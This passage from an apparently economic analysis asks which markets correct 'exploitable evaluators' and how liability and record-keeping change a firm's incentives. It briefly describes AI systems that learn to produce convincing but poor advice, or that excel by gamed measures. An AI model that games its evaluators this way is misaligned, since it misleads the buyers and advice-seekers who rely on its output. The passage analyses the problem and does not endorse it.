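M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but found the declaration unsatisfying. He argues that nobody should be surprised that corporations have commercial aims. He adds that universities have spent decades judging people by publication lists and citation counts, so it would be strange for them to blame machines for excelling by those measures. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards. His point fits the buyer model well, because a university that hires by counting papers has adopted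 an evaluator that takes little effort to use.

### Which markets should correct exploitable evaluators

The following division is an inference from the small model and these cases, and no sales data confirm it. Markets should correct exploitable evaluators fastest where failures are frequent, show up quickly and cost the buyer money. Software that speeds up a company's own computers fits this description, since engineers can time it on real work and compare outputs. So does routine code that crashes soon after release. Buyers in these markets may still adopt a bad evaluator, but they should find out within weeks or months.

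Large buyers should do better than small ones, because they see more failures and can spread the cost of an audit over more tasks. Small buyers could benefit if suppliers publish audits or insurers demand them. Formal proofs are also a favourable case because anyone can rerun the checker, but buyers still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

Competition punishes exploitable evaluators less reliably in security, because a hidden flaw may stay unnoticed for years, and when criminals use it, much of the harm can fall on people whose data the buyer held. Bad advice on health, careers or long-term strategy is also hard to detect, because people rarely learn what would have happened if they had taken different advice. Customer satisfaction is weak evidence of quality in these markets, since a system that learned to produce convincing advice, whether or not it was good, could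 keep customers satisfied for a long time.

Competition offers the least protection against rare disasters that harm outsiders and cost more than the responsible firm could pay. Buyers learn almost nothing about the risk from their own experience, and even a fully liable firm can lose only what it owns. Competition also does little to protect research whose value lies in understanding, because its funders often count papers or solved problems instead.

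Liability can make a firm pay for harm to others, but only when someone traces the harm. If victims trace 30% of failures and courts award exactly the loss from each one, the firm in the small model expects to pay $30 per task and keeps the cheap evaluator. Awards would have to exceed the harm by more than a third to change its decision, and reach 3.3 times the harm for it to expect to pay for the whole loss. Requiring firms to keep records of what their AI systems did could have the same effect by raising the share of failures that people trace, at least where an investigator can reconstruct what went wrong.
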